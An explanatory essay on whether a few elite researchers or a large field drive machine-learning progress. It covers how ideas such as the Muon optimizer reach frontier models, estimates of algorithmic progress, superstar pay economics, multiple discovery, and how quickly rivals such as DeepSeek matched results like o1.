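# Who makes machine learning's major innovations, and how many people can do large-scale research

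## What counts as an innovation, a researcher and large-scale research

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which people fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules. The leading systems today are mostly large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They learn from vast collections of text and code to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A laboratory produces such a model in a training run, which can use thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Frontier laboratories are the organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability.

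Some names appear repeatedly on the papers that introduced the methods behind these models. How much that matters for the pace of progress depends partly on evidence and partly on definitions, since people use "innovation" and "AI researcher" to mean very different things.

### How an idea reaches a leading model

An idea starts as a proposed change to the network's design, to the data or to the way the parameters adjust during training. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They described a loop in which they form a hypothesis, design an experiment, run it, interpret the result and begin again. There are smaller loops within this one, because explaining a bug or an odd result also takes a guess and a test. Six stressed that the planning at the start matters a great deal, although it takes little time. All eight found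 engineering and debugging slow, and one expected a fairly complex method to need five rounds of debugging.

No laboratory can afford to try every proposal at full size, so researchers try it on small models first. The AI company Reflection set out its procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its researchers tested each change on a "ladder" of models that rose from about 300 million parameters to 6 billion, below a target model that uses 23 billion parameters for any one token. They first trained an unaltered baseline on every rung and fitted a curve to the results:

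L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power a run uses, and L is the loss, the model's prediction error on text kept out of training. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards a floor, c, as C grows. The researchers took the loss an altered model reached and used the curve to find how much computing power the baseline would have needed to match it. To get the change's compute efficiency, they divided that amount by what the altered model used. If the altered model used 100 units and the baseline would have needed 110, the compute efficiency is 1.10.

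Reflection's team treated differences of less than 5 percent as noise. They accepted a change only if the gain held up from rung to rung without harming stability or worsening results on later tests. Occasionally they bundled many changes and trained the next-largest model with all of them. This is a sensible precaution because improvements can yield less together than the product of their separate gains, as experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) show. The developers of the Ling models used a similar system, called a wind tunnel, to choose features for a model with a trillion parameters. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that their conclusions from several model sizes were more reliable than those from a single size.

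It is still unclear how small the first tests can be, and the answer affects who can take part. Reflection's researchers found little signal in models below half a billion parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, got useful results from models of 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one chip. To do so, they had to search thoroughly over hyperparameters, the settings (such as the size of each adjustment step) that people fix before training. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not recover the regular relation between size and loss; with 256 they recovered it accurately. Smaller models are more sensitive to these settings. About 8 percent of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, against 28 percent at 134 million. But the largest model in their study had 268 million parameters,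 fewer than the smallest model in Reflection's ladder, so their result makes small-scale research look more promising but does not show that the findings carry over to a leading model.

Changes that survive go into the final run. Reflection's took just under four weeks on 6,144 chips, followed by another four weeks of training by trial and error on tasks, using about 10,500 chips. Runs this large require a skill that researchers hardly use in small experiments. Owen's interviewees who worked on small models barely mentioned running experiments as a separate task, while those close to large runs described it as a serious difficulty; one kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs. No single cluster of machines was big enough to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025. In remarks reproduced on the web page *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said his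 team had to spread training over several clusters and change the software that kept track of the run.

Muon has recently gone through all these stages. It is an optimizer, a rule for updating a model's parameters after each batch of examples. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed it as a replacement for the standard optimizer, AdamW, in a network's inner layers. They claimed that, on a 124-million-parameter model, it made over 30 percent better use of training data for under 3 percent more running time. J. Liu and colleagues then added weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, and adjusted the size of the updates. With these changes, they trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens, according to *MuonAll* (2025).

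Instability became a concern at a trillion parameters, so the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI added a technique called QK-clip to control it. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without one sudden jump in the loss. Its competitor DeepSeek used Muon for most parts of the model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) but left out QK-clip, because the model's design already kept the values that cause instability from growing too large. Larger tests also exposed a limit that the original benchmark could not have shown. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), experiments on networks that include a different type of layer, Mamba, went better when AdamW still updated some of that layer's weights.

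Muon therefore needed someone to think of it, as well as people who could write efficient training code, keep a large cluster running and diagnose problems in training runs. These need not be the same people. According to Owen's interviews, senior researchers did more of the planning and junior researchers did more of the engineering.

### Innovation and progress

A major innovation is a method or finding that leading laboratories adopted in later models and that measurably improved what those models achieve for a given cost. The Muon optimizer meets both conditions, but a much-cited paper doesn't count if no leading laboratory adopted its method. Outsiders can rarely see a laboratory adopt a method it never published, so this definition biases any list of major innovations towards public work.

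Algorithmic progress, the wider term, means improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less computing power. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated its speed from more than 200 language models that appeared from 2012 onwards. According to a summary by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, they found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. They estimated that the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models, was equivalent to almost two years of such progress.

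These figures are less certain than they look. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and an argument by Whitfill (2025) that the true figure may be about ten times smaller because the models with better methods also tended to be larger. The paper's experiments show that the measured rate depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. The paper also tests whether the gain from replacing older networks with Transformers grows with model size. If gains do depend on size, an innovation can be major in a large model and trivial in a small one. Ho and colleagues' method also does not measure gains on practical tasks such as coding and mathematics.

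Algorithmic progress also includes the many improvements of 5 or 10 percent that pass a test like Reflection's and that nobody outside the company will remember. If most progress comes from these, the people behind the famous ideas account for less of it than their fame suggests.

### Computing power, taste and tacit knowledge

Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to try ideas, rather than for final training runs or serving users. Lourie and colleagues describe it as the largest part of the cost of developing a model. The proportion varies. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that experiments and debugging for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, took over 160,000 chip-hours. That was more than half as many as the final run took, or over a third of the combined total. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025)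 drew on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies and concluded that experiment compute would probably hold back progress even if research labour became abundant.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue and interpreting the results, is valuable when experiments are expensive. *TastyBench*, which proposes a way to measure this skill, divides it into strategic taste (choosing a problem) and tactical taste (choosing how to approach it), and treats taste as a multiplier on computing power. For example, if one researcher finds a good idea in every three trials and another in every nine, the first needs a third as many experiments to find the same number of good ideas. *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes picking informative experiments from drawing general lessons from the results, though the word "taste" tends to cover both. It also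 treats the number of experiments as a factor in discovery, so a researcher with mediocre taste and many chips may still discover more than a gifted one with few.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and that nobody has written down in papers. One of Owen's interviewees said that much of their job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, work that would never appear in a typical research paper. Another had worked out for themselves how a chip's hardware operated so they could write faster code for it. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that published reports present the choices that worked and omit the late-night debugging. The playbook is an attempt to write such knowledge down, so tacit knowledge can spread if the people who have it choose to share it. It is harder to say how fast it spreads without their help.

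### Credit, contribution and necessity

Counting authors, the obvious way to find out who makes major innovations, does not distinguish between three things: whether a person is named on the paper, whether they contributed to the result, and whether the result would have come much later or not at all without them.

Lists of names are a rough guide to contribution even in simple cases. The citation that Jordan and colleagues supply for Muon lists seven authors, while their public code repository lists four contributors. Some of the seven may have supplied ideas or experiments rather than code, but the record doesn't show which. Outsiders can learn even less from reports on large models. Reflection's report names a team as its author on the first page and lists contributors near the end, but that list doesn't by itself show whose decision mattered most. A model can also depend on work done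 outside the company that built it. DeepSeek's researchers cite both Jordan's and Liu's groups for the optimizer they used, but a citation doesn't add those groups to the report's author count.

Whether an innovation was necessary depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. The two years that Ho and colleagues assign to the Transformer measure the size of the gain, not how long the field would have waited if its inventors had worked on something else. That wait could have been a few months if another group was close. In a smaller case, Moonshot's team relied on QK-clip, but DeepSeek's team reached a stable design by another route.

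A second case is where to place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range. Lourie and colleagues say the field took years to settle this. Using small models and careful tuning, they found that normalizing before each main operation works better as models grow. That suggests the delay came more from poor methods than from a shortage of exceptional researchers. But they already knew in 2026 which question was worth asking, and finding such a question is a large part of the difficulty of research.

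### Measures of concentration

Two statistics summarise how unevenly credit is distributed. The top share is the fraction of all output produced by the most productive 1 or 10 percent of people. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, where one person has everything.

If one author has ten credits for innovations and nine others have one each, the top tenth is one person with 10 of the 19 credits, or 53 percent. The Gini coefficient compares every author with all ten authors, including themselves, which makes 100 comparisons. Eighteen of these are between the leading author and someone else, and each shows a difference of nine credits. The rest show no difference, so the average difference is 162 ÷ 100 = 1.62. Dividing this by twice the average number of credits, 2 × 1.9 = 3.8, gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.43.

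If we add ninety researchers with no credits, the innovations and their authors stay the same, but the top tenth now consists of the original ten people, who hold 100 percent of the credits. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.94. A study that counts only people with at least one innovation will therefore find far less concentration than a study that counts everyone who tried. Neither is wrong, but their results are not comparable.

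### What "AI talent" can mean

The same difficulty applies to the talent pool, meaning the people who can currently do a specified kind of research. "AI talent" can mean thousands of people or hundreds of thousands, depending on the kind of research.

The largest group is people who use machine-learning tools, such as an analyst who fits a standard model to sales data or a programmer who builds a product on a laboratory's model. Most of them have never tried to improve the methods. Published researchers are a subset of this group who have had at least one machine-learning paper accepted, on a subject such as medical images or theory. Fewer people have worked on a large training run and seen first-hand what goes wrong on thousands of chips. The smallest group has directed such a run, deciding which changes to include and taking responsibility for the result when the loss did not fall as expected.

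The groups do not nest perfectly, since some engineers on large runs have never published. Working on a large model can also involve different kinds of experience. Four of Owen's eight interviewees had helped develop leading language models, but one of them had concentrated on evaluating models after training, which does not prepare someone to keep a training run going.

Large-scale machine-learning research means work on methods designed for, or tested in, training runs on thousands of chips. Reflection's work on Beam qualifies. Jordan and colleagues' benchmark of Muon does not qualify on its own, but it introduced a method that was later used to train trillion-parameter models. So a major innovation can begin outside the group that does large-scale research, even if that group has to finish it. Past experience is also only a proxy for ability, because a count of people who have done this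 work leaves out those who could do it but have never had the chips.

One view is that a few people with exceptional taste and rare experience with large training runs produce most of the important ideas, so the pace of progress depends on them and on how many others could match them. The opposing view is that someone else would soon have had most of those ideas, so the pace depends on computing power and the accumulated work of a much larger field, and losing any small group would change little.

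## The case that a few researchers drive progress

Executives competing for these researchers have stated this view most plainly. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that companies hoped a few algorithmic ideas would be enough to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every way, and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find them (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). Altman himself had doubts. He thought far more people were capable of the work, and said some companies had decided to go after "a few shiny names".

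In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that small teams of talented people seemed best for frontier research. By contrast, he said, hundreds or thousands of people can improve the software that selects posts and adverts for Facebook and Instagram at once, because each can test a change without understanding the whole system. For leading AI research, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". He has a point, because someone who knows every change to a model can more easily see which ones will clash.

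In June 2026 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers could make meaningful advances (Çıtak, 2026). But he was discussing Biohub, the nonprofit medical research organisation he runs with Priscilla Chan, so the number may not apply to a laboratory that trains general-purpose models. Meta's own small group is part of an operation that, according to Fortune (2025), has thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. Zuckerberg also had reasons to talk up elite researchers, since he was recruiting them and had to justify the cost to shareholders.

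### The argument from scarce experiments

The argument for these claims starts with the shortage of compute for experiments. Cheap tests on small models can't settle every question, and large tests are very expensive. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on AI hiring from Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), says the computing for one complete experiment, such as training a base model, costs tens of millions of yuan and sometimes over 100 million (about $14 million). If a laboratory can run only a few such experiments, how much it learns depends heavily on which ones it picks.

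The shortage is also a reason to keep teams small. Zuckerberg told investors that he wanted Meta's researchers to have more computing power per person. If 20 people share a cluster instead of 200, each gets ten times as many chips.

Some researchers may also need fewer experiments to get the same result. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, describes "yolo runs", in which a researcher uses intuition to combine many ambitious changes in one training run. Most people would have to test the changes one by one, as Reflection's team did on its ladder of models. Correctly combining eight changes at once saves most of the cost of eight tests, but a researcher who gets the combination wrong has wasted a large run and may not know which change was responsible.

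On this view, a laboratory can't make up for mediocre choices of experiments by hiring more people to choose. Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of the ten, and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers does little to help, because the laboratory can still run only ten experiments and still gets insights from two.

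The superstar therefore gets 50 percent more insights from the same chips. The very good researcher, who gets two insights from every ten experiments, would need 15 experiments to get three. If each experiment costs 50 million yuan, or about $7 million, the additional five cost roughly $35 million. On those assumptions, the laboratory could pay the superstar $30 million more than the very good researcher and still save about $5 million in a single round of experiments.

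This result depends on the very good researchers all having the same two insights. Suppose instead that each has an independent one-in-five chance of learning something from each experiment. The chance that two of them both learn nothing from an experiment is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so together they would learn from 3.6 of the ten experiments on average, more than the superstar would. Extra people can therefore help a good deal with interpreting results, provided they notice different things.

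Additional researchers help less if the problem is choosing experiments. People may learn little from a badly chosen experiment, however many of them study the results. Ten very good researchers could each propose their favourite experiment, but someone would still have to pick the best proposals, and few people have that skill.

Epoch AI also cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search independently for ideas and find new ones at a rate proportional to how many are left. If one team finds half of the discoverable ideas, a second equally good team adds a quarter of the original total and a third adds an eighth. The value of additional researchers of the same quality therefore falls exponentially. Epoch AI notes that researchers differ from one another and can coordinate, which would weaken the effect. The model also implies that a laboratory with several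 superstars may gain little from one more.

The last step in the argument is that few people get the chance to learn to choose well. Researchers in China use the word "recipe" for the details of a training run, including model size, data mixture, the order of training and the tricks that make it work. They learn these details through expensive trial and error. Wallstreetcn reports that only a few leading companies and laboratories have enough chips and data for their staff to gain experience of training on 10,000 chips, and that few of those staff ever direct a run.

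The number of places to learn large-scale research may be shrinking too. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimated that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still sustain heavy investment in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main collection of data. A gifted researcher elsewhere may have no chance to find out which of their ideas work at that scale.

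If all of this is right, a laboratory that lacks good judgement can't fix this by hiring many graduates. It has to wait years for its own people to learn, or hire people who have already learned at a rival laboratory.

### What employers pay

Employers pay researchers as though they believe at least some of this. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, superstars at frontier laboratories earn over $30 million a year, about 600 times the $50,000 or so earned by a postdoc, a researcher on a temporary contract after a doctorate. Superstars also earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who make around $1 million. The postdoc estimate comes from US National Science Foundation data, but the superstar estimate comes from news reports and is much less certain.

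*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a working paper with firmer data, shows a smaller gap. It combines publication records with US Census data on employers and employees to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Both sets of figures can be right, because the top 1 percent of such a large group includes many people outside the frontier laboratories, and a few enormous salaries have a limited effect on the group's figure.

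Reports of Meta's offers in 2025 also need careful reading. Altman claimed that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, plus more than that in annual pay, to employees he was trying to keep. Fortune also reported packages above $100 million but said companies typically spread them over several years. Over four years, $100 million comes to $25 million a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for superstars. The annual pay Altman described is several times higher.

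Companies have also made large deals mainly to hire particular people. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a start-up, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its superintelligence team. Meta also received a minority stake in the company, so the $14.3 billion wasn't simply the price of hiring Wang.

Google's 2024 deal with the start-up Character.AI is a clearer case. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 Transformer paper and whose name recurs on major innovations. Shazeer had left in 2021, after Google refused to release a chatbot he had helped build. When he returned, Google made him a co-leader of work on its Gemini models.

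He stayed for less than two years. *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese article from Ifeng (凤凰网) on departures from Google, dates the announcement of his move to OpenAI to 18 June 2026. A day later, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving Google for Anthropic. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May.

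Before he left, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google was cutting the team's computing power in favour of another project, according to Mint. This fits the claim that even the best researcher needs chips, but it fits less well with the idea that Google considered his judgement irreplaceable, because the company had paid billions for it and then moved chips away from his team.

Andrew Tulloch, who joined Meta from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, also stayed only a short time. According to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Meta offered him $1.5 billion over six years, an average of $250 million a year, and his next employer is Anthropic. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its new Muse models. How much of the $1.5 billion he received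 is unknown.

Investors have made similar bets on founders. *Which AI Researchers Have the Most Valuable Skills?* (Schwarz, 2026) lists three start-ups that raised money mainly because of their founder's reputation as a researcher. After their first funding rounds, investors valued Ilya Sutskever's company at $5 billion, Mira Murati's at $12 billion and Yann LeCun's at $4.5 billion. These valuations also reflect the other people a famous founder might attract and a small chance of an enormous profit, so they aren't estimates of the value of one person's research.

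Chinese AI companies also pay a few researchers far more than the rest, although reports disagree about how much. ChinaTechNews puts elite packages at up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. Wallstreetcn reports that a few people at each company earn over 100 million yuan, at least 30 times the 2 to 3 million yuan it reports for ordinary researchers on the main models.

Some Chinese companies have put recruits from American laboratories in charge of whole departments. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* reports that ByteDance made Wu Yonghui, a former Google DeepMind vice-president, head of its model research in February 2025. Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher born in 1998, and in July 2026 merged its language and multimodal departments under him. Multimodal models handle images, sound or video as well as text.

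### Why a large pay gap can come from a small difference in ability

The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability produce large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and a larger quantity of labour can't easily replace higher quality. He called this the superstar effect. Because of it, someone who earns a hundred times as much as another person need not be anywhere near a hundred times better.

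Suppose a laboratory's models bring in $10 billion a year. A very good researcher's decisions add 1 percent to that, or $100 million, and a superstar's add 1.3 percent, or $130 million. If very good researchers are plentiful, competition between them holds their pay near what they could earn elsewhere, say $300,000. The superstar is worth $30 million more to the laboratory, so rivals could bid as much as $30.3 million. The superstar would then earn about a hundred times as much as the very good researcher while being 30 percent better. At a company with $10 million in revenue, the same difference in ability would be worth only $30,000.

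The example fails if the contributions of ordinary staff add up. Two very good researchers would then bring in $200 million for $600,000, and the laboratory would have no reason to pay for the superstar.

Epoch AI's essay uses US wage data to show how much market size matters. Actors can reach millions of people with one performance, and those at the 90th percentile of pay earn 4.2 times the median. For truck drivers, who serve one client at a time, the ratio is 1.4. AI researchers' reach is closer to that of actors, because almost a billion people use ChatGPT, which relies on a few underlying models. The essay argues that the second condition also holds, because laboratories can run only so many experiments and hiring more staff doesn't produce better judgement.

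The superstar effect is therefore a strong objection to inferring a hundredfold gap in quality from a hundredfold gap in pay. But the effect occurs only if more researchers can't easily replace better ones, which people who think a few researchers drive progress already believe. Someone could accept Rosen's explanation in full and still believe that a laboratory with a superstar will learn things that a laboratory with ten very good researchers will miss. Measuring the difference in quality requires evidence other than pay.

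### Secrets, management and racing

Pay may also reflect things that have little to do with research ability. Leading researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A recruit who can tell a new employer that five $7 million experiments aren't worth trying could save it $35 million. But an employer needs to learn this only once, and the information loses its value as the field moves on.

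When a company hires a researcher from a competitor, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is paying for talent or for information about the competitor's methods. Zhou Chang left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024 for a package above 10 million yuan, and Wallstreetcn credits him with a rapid advance in ByteDance's multimodal models. He may have had better ideas than the people already there, or he may have known what had worked at Alibaba. Wallstreetcn also reports that some candidates start describing their team's methods during job interviews.

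Part of the money pays for management. Noam Brown, whom Epoch AI cites as an example of a superstar, recently described himself as a manager at OpenAI, and Yao's job at Tencent includes coordinating work on text, images, video and sound. A good manager can raise the output of a hundred people without having any of the important ideas. Epoch AI expects this kind of work to become more valuable as researchers spend more time directing AI systems. In January 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that "a single, very talented person" was starting to complete projects that used to need big teams, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026).

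Competition between laboratories pushes pay up further. Epoch AI says that automating much of human labour could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If companies believe they are racing to do this, even a slightly better chance of winning is worth a great deal to them. Raising the chance of gaining $10 trillion by one-hundredth of a percentage point has an expected value of $1 billion. The essay compares this to high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to complete trades slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

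Finance firms also compete for the same people. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* reports that firms that trade using mathematical models typically offer people with doctorates in machine learning and related fields $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year. This helps explain why AI laboratories pay ordinary researchers so well, but it can't explain packages of $30 million.

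Pay is useful evidence of what employers believe. Companies that know their own research in detail have repeatedly paid tens of millions of dollars for one person when they could have hired dozens of capable people for the same money. They would be unlikely to do this if they thought those people were good substitutes. Epoch AI acknowledges, however, that laboratories may misjudge how much researcher quality matters. Several expensive hires also left quickly, although that doesn't prove their work was poor.

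Companies also base pay on how much a researcher would help them against rivals, which can be much more than the researcher would help the field. Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI, for example, did not change the number of researchers in the world with his abilities. Such moves can even make each individual less important, because people take their know-how with them, and a secret that justified an enormous salary at one company can soon be widely known at several. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year and that roughly 30 of them went to Tencent.

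## The case that no small group is indispensable

Altman had doubts about the bet on a "medium-sized handful" of people. Ma reported that in the same CNBC interview he said there were probably "many thousands of people that we could find" and "tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of people in the world" capable of the work. He gave no basis for these numbers, and he had a reason to prefer large ones because Meta was trying to hire his staff. He was also counting people who could do the work if given the chance, a much larger group than those who have already done it.

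If Altman is right, losing any particular group of researchers would do the field little harm. One argument for this view is that other people would soon have had the same ideas. A separate argument is that most ideas depended on better chips, software and data, so more or better researchers couldn't have produced them much sooner.

### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery happens when several people find the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and natural selection, and asked whether inventions were inevitable. In a 1961 paper, Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries appear to have a single author only because rivals drop their own work once someone else publishes. He thought a genius makes discoveries that many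 lesser scientists would otherwise have made between them, so losing that person would slow a field without leaving a permanent gap.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) found many simultaneous breakthroughs among Nobel Prize-winning papers, including the work on the Higgs mechanism in physics. Its researchers checked 80 papers, and 34 of them acknowledged an independent discovery of the same thing. The researchers were looking for such cases, so this proportion doesn't measure how common multiple discovery is in science as a whole.

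Mathematics also has cases of multiple discovery. Mathematicians in Japan and Switzerland discovered the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers, at almost the same time. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) cites research that considers the two discoveries independent.

The best-known case in machine learning is backpropagation, which works backwards through a network's calculations to find how each parameter affected the error, so that training can adjust all the parameters at once. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general calculation in Finland in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed a version in his 1974 Harvard thesis. Yann LeCun and David Parker each described one in 1985. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method famous.

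Similar methods have also appeared within months of each other. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new data. Danilo Rezende and two colleagues posted essentially the same method in January 2014. In May 2015 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group introduced Highway Networks, which let signals bypass layers so that people could train much deeper networks. That December a Microsoft team published ResNet, a simpler design with the same purpose, and described Highway Networks as concurrent work. Schmidhuber, who is a party to several disputes of this kind, regards ResNet as a special case of his group's design.

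Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. The two papers on variational autoencoders came out within a month of each other, so neither group had much time to copy the other. The gap between Highway Networks and ResNet was longer, at seven months. With backpropagation, it isn't obvious that everyone found the same thing, because Linnainmaa described a way to calculate derivatives and the 1986 paper showed what networks could learn with it.

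A simple model shows how much a field depends on a single discoverer. Dean Simonton, whose 1978 paper *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) cites, studied independent discovery using the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = m^k e^(−m) / k!

Here m is the average number of people who independently find an idea within some period, such as three years, and P(k) is the chance that exactly k people do. If m is 1, 37 percent of ideas have no finder, 37 percent have one, and 26 percent have two or more. So 58 percent of the ideas that anyone finds have only one finder. If that person had been doing something else, the field would have waited longer for the idea. When the field grows and m rises to 2, the share with one finder falls to 31 percent.

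But m probably varies between ideas. If an idea is so hard that m is 0.1, and it is found at all, there is a 95 percent chance that it has only one finder. Someone who believes that a few researchers drive progress can therefore accept all the documented cases and argue that the most valuable ideas have a low m. Backpropagation and ResNet are evidence against this argument, because they are among the most valuable ideas in machine learning. However, people search hard for the precursors of famous ideas, so the record may exaggerate how often someone else was close.

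### Many small advances

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, the economist argued that progress is usually not very "lumpy", meaning that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones now and then.

Hanson's main evidence was citations. He said that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of all citations and that the pattern is much the same in every academic field, so he saw little reason to expect AI to be an exception. He also pointed to the performance of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. It improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

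He also argued that a big idea usually needs many small, matching insights before it works, which spreads its effect over time. Muon fits this description, since it needed several additions before it could train the largest models. Small gains can also add up. About 47 improvements of 5 percent would equal one tenfold improvement if their effects multiplied fully, although in practice gains often overlap.

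But citations are a weak measure of the size of an advance. If they depend on a paper's rank within its field, which Hanson considers unlikely, every field will show the same pattern no matter how lumpy its progress is. Small advances can also produce a sudden jump when none of them is useful alone. The steps towards the first nuclear bomb, for example, added no explosive power to any weapon until the whole device worked.

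A more serious difficulty is that we can't infer who made advances from their size. The same 20 people could have made most of the small improvements as well as the large ones. Hanson's argument counts against dependence on a small group only if many people can find small improvements. This is plausible, because a 5 percent gain in training efficiency is presumably easier to find than the Transformer, but it needs separate evidence.

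### How quickly rivals catch up

If many groups are capable of major innovations, rivals should be able to match a leading result soon after it appears. OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, came 23 months after the original. OpenAI's core team had about 25 people and Meta's had 11. Computing, including experiments, cost an estimated $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. The cost fell partly because chips had improved and more software and research were public.

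The gap was shorter for reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024 and the full version that December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*. That was just over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full version. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, including sets of competition mathematics and software problems.

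*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's researchers took V3-Base, a language model they had already trained, and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the researchers collected thousands of examples of more readable reasoning and applied reinforcement learning again. They then had the model generate answers, selected the good ones and trained it on these along with examples that didn't involve reasoning. A last round of reinforcement learning refined the model's reasoning and made it more helpful and less likely to cause harm.

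DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, both announced in the same week, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In a blog post on attempts to replicate o1, Synthesis AI says R1 confirmed many of the ideas behind reasoning models and made them public.

But copying a result is easier when you know it is possible. OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret, but it had announced that reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning and that results kept getting better with more training and more time spent on each answer. A rival could then spend heavily on the same approach with much less risk of finding nothing.

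GPT-3 is good evidence for this reply. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model, but hadn't recognised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. It estimates that if OpenAI had not published its work, another developer would have taken about six months to develop a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. Even the upper end is a short wait, but the estimate is a judgement about a hypothetical case.

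DeepSeek may also have copied more directly, through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of this, but he gave no details. DeepSeek's rebuttal persuaded some outside researchers. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's data.

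DeepSeek was also working in this direction before o1 appeared. In February 2024 its researchers published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm they later used for R1. They might have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, but probably not by January 2025. The four-month gap between o1 and R1 is therefore probably the minimum time the field would have waited without o1, unless another laboratory was already close and hadn't said so.

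### Who worked at DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a team of new graduates of top universities, doctoral interns in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of university, according to KrASIA. That makes the company's success stronger evidence that no small group is indispensable than if it had hired a few famous researchers from America. The team did have a rich backer. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* notes that High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang had run before, provided all of the company's funding.

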